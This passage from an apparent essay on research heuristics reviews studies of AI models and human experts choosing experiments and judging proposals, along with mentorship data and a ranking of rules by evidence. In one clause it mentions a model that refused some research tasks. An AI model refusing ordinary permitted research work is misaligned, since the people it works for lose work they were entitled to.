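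The records of these runs also contain some evidence about the rules. The most successful experts first measured how much the score varied between identical runs, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a new seed, yet it roughly matched the best experts, with a multiplier of 1.68 (range 0.76 to 3.81) on the seven tasks it didn't refuse. It might have done even better if it had followed this rule.

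In another version, the team required Opus 5.0 to keep thinking between experiments. It then often wrote down numerical predictions and conditions for stopping, and searched more of the literature. It used its computing time 1.38 times as efficiently as before, but the range of 0.86 to 2.18 includes 1, which would mean no improvement. The extra thinking changed several habits at once, so even a clear gain wouldn't have shown which habit helped.

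### Why these results can all be true

| Study | Decision | Standard | People | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues | Which of two published ideas works better | Benchmark results | 48.9% | 64.4% |
| Baig and colleagues | Which of two safety proposals is better | A confident researcher's preference | 77% | 60% |
| Jaffe and Sherburn | Which experiment to run next | Computing time to reach a score | 1 (best attempts) | 2.3 |

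These studies tested people under different conditions, which may explain why people seem to do well in one and badly in another. When researchers judged ideas quickly, the majority vote of five was right 48.9% of the time in Wen's study, and individuals in Baig's agreed with one another 53% of the time before any discussion. The team got the 77% figure only after removing the close calls. Both studies suggest that quick opinions about an idea are weak evidence.

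The models' results also differ because their tasks differed. Opus 5.5 could try an idea, see the score and correct its mistakes, while the models in the other two studies had to decide without running anything. Wen's model needed training on thousands of past outcomes to beat chance, and nobody has a comparable collection of safety proposals with known outcomes.

A low score on *TASTE* might come from good judgment. Suppose the proposal the researchers preferred is the better one in 80% of pairs. A model that always picked the better proposal would then score only 80%. A model that picked it 90% of the time, with errors independent of the researchers', would score 74%, below the 77% for people. On the same assumptions, Fable 5's score of 60% would mean it picked the better proposal about 67% of the time. The benchmark can show that models don't yet share these researchers' preferences, but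 not whose preferences would lead to better research.

### What mentors pass on

Students also learn by working with a senior researcher, which is much better documented. *Mentorship and protégé success in STEM fields* (Ma, Mukherjee and Uzzi, 2020) followed 37,157 mentors and students in biomedicine, chemistry, mathematics and physics. It compared the students of mentors who later won a scientific prize with the students of mentors who didn't, matching the mentors on 11 characteristics, including citations and number of students. It counted a winner's students only if they graduated before the prize. The table shows how many times as likely the future winners' students were to reach each outcome.

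| Student's later success | Simple comparison | After further adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Won a scientific prize | 5.2 | 2.1 |
| Elected to the US National Academy of Sciences | 4.4 | 1.4 |
| Achieved both and was in the top quarter for citations | 5.4 | 1.5 |

The large drop after adjustment shows how much the simple comparison depends on other differences between students. But the adjusted figures may be too low, because the analysis also adjusts for the students' citations, which good mentoring could have increased.

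Students who worked on different topics from their mentors and wrote few papers with them were more successful. That fits the idea that good mentors teach general skills, such as how to choose and present a problem. The team suggests that much of this knowledge is hard to write down and that people learn it by working together. If so, reading a mentor's essay might be much less useful than working with them.

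The students weren't randomly assigned to mentors. The best students may have recognised future prizewinners in ways the 11 characteristics didn't capture, and prizewinners may also be able to help former students win prizes. The data also don't show what advice the mentors gave, and they don't cover machine learning. *Intellectual synthesis in mentorship determines success in academic careers* (Liénard, Achakulvisut and colleagues, 2018) studied 18,856 biomedical researchers and found that postdoctoral mentors mattered more for success than PhD mentors. This is also a correlation, and researchers who are already doing well may find it easier to join a good group after the PhD.

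### The rules ranked by support

Support for the rules comes from arithmetic, experiments and testimony. A correct calculation holds if its assumptions do, but it still needs realistic numbers. An experiment can show what happens in practice, though its results may apply only in similar conditions. Testimony is useful for finding rules worth testing, but it is the most prone to survivorship bias and faulty memory. The ranking below is a judgment, and the order of neighbouring rules is uncertain.

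| Rule | Main support | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Start with a simple baseline | Experiment: simple or well-tuned older methods often matched new ones | How often a losing method later wins |
| Run sanity checks before trusting a result | Arithmetic, and documented bugs | How often surprising results are bugs |
| Read the raw data | Arithmetic on samples, and audits that found faulty tests and labels | How much time it deserves |
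| Find out cheaply whether the doubtful parts can work | Arithmetic: the proof of the ordering rule | Good estimates of the chance of failure |
| Shorten the feedback loop | Arithmetic, and research on how experts learn | A comparison of faster and slower researchers |
| Write down what you expect | Indirect evidence: fewer positive results in registered reports | A trial that assigns researchers at random |
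| Read a few papers closely, then start | Indirect experiments on how designers copy examples | Evidence from research projects |
| Keep track of results that do not fit | Testimony, and well-known discoveries | A count of anomalies that led nowhere |
| Work on something that would matter if it succeeded | Testimony, with some data on citations and prizes | Records of failed projects |
| Do not drop a problem too soon | Testimony, and models in which the answer depends on the cost of switching | Records of people who persisted and failed |

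The advice to compare against baselines has the strongest evidence, because several groups have retested published methods in machine learning itself and repeatedly found that an apparent gain disappeared when the method was compared with simple alternatives. The evidence for reading raw data consists mostly of faults that people found by doing so. The gorilla experiment was small and adds little support.

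The best-supported rules mostly concern how to test an idea or check a result. Rules about which problem to choose and how long to persist have the weakest support. Researchers get little feedback on those decisions, so even those with long experience may not have learned much about making them. Failures of this kind are also the hardest to find, because abandoned projects are rarely published.

AI agents could make some of these rules easier to test. A person can't repeat a PhD with a different rule, but a team can give the same project to 100 copies of an agent and tell half of them, chosen at random, to measure how noisy the score is before trying to improve it. The result would apply directly only to agents on projects with a usable score, and people might benefit more or less from the rule.
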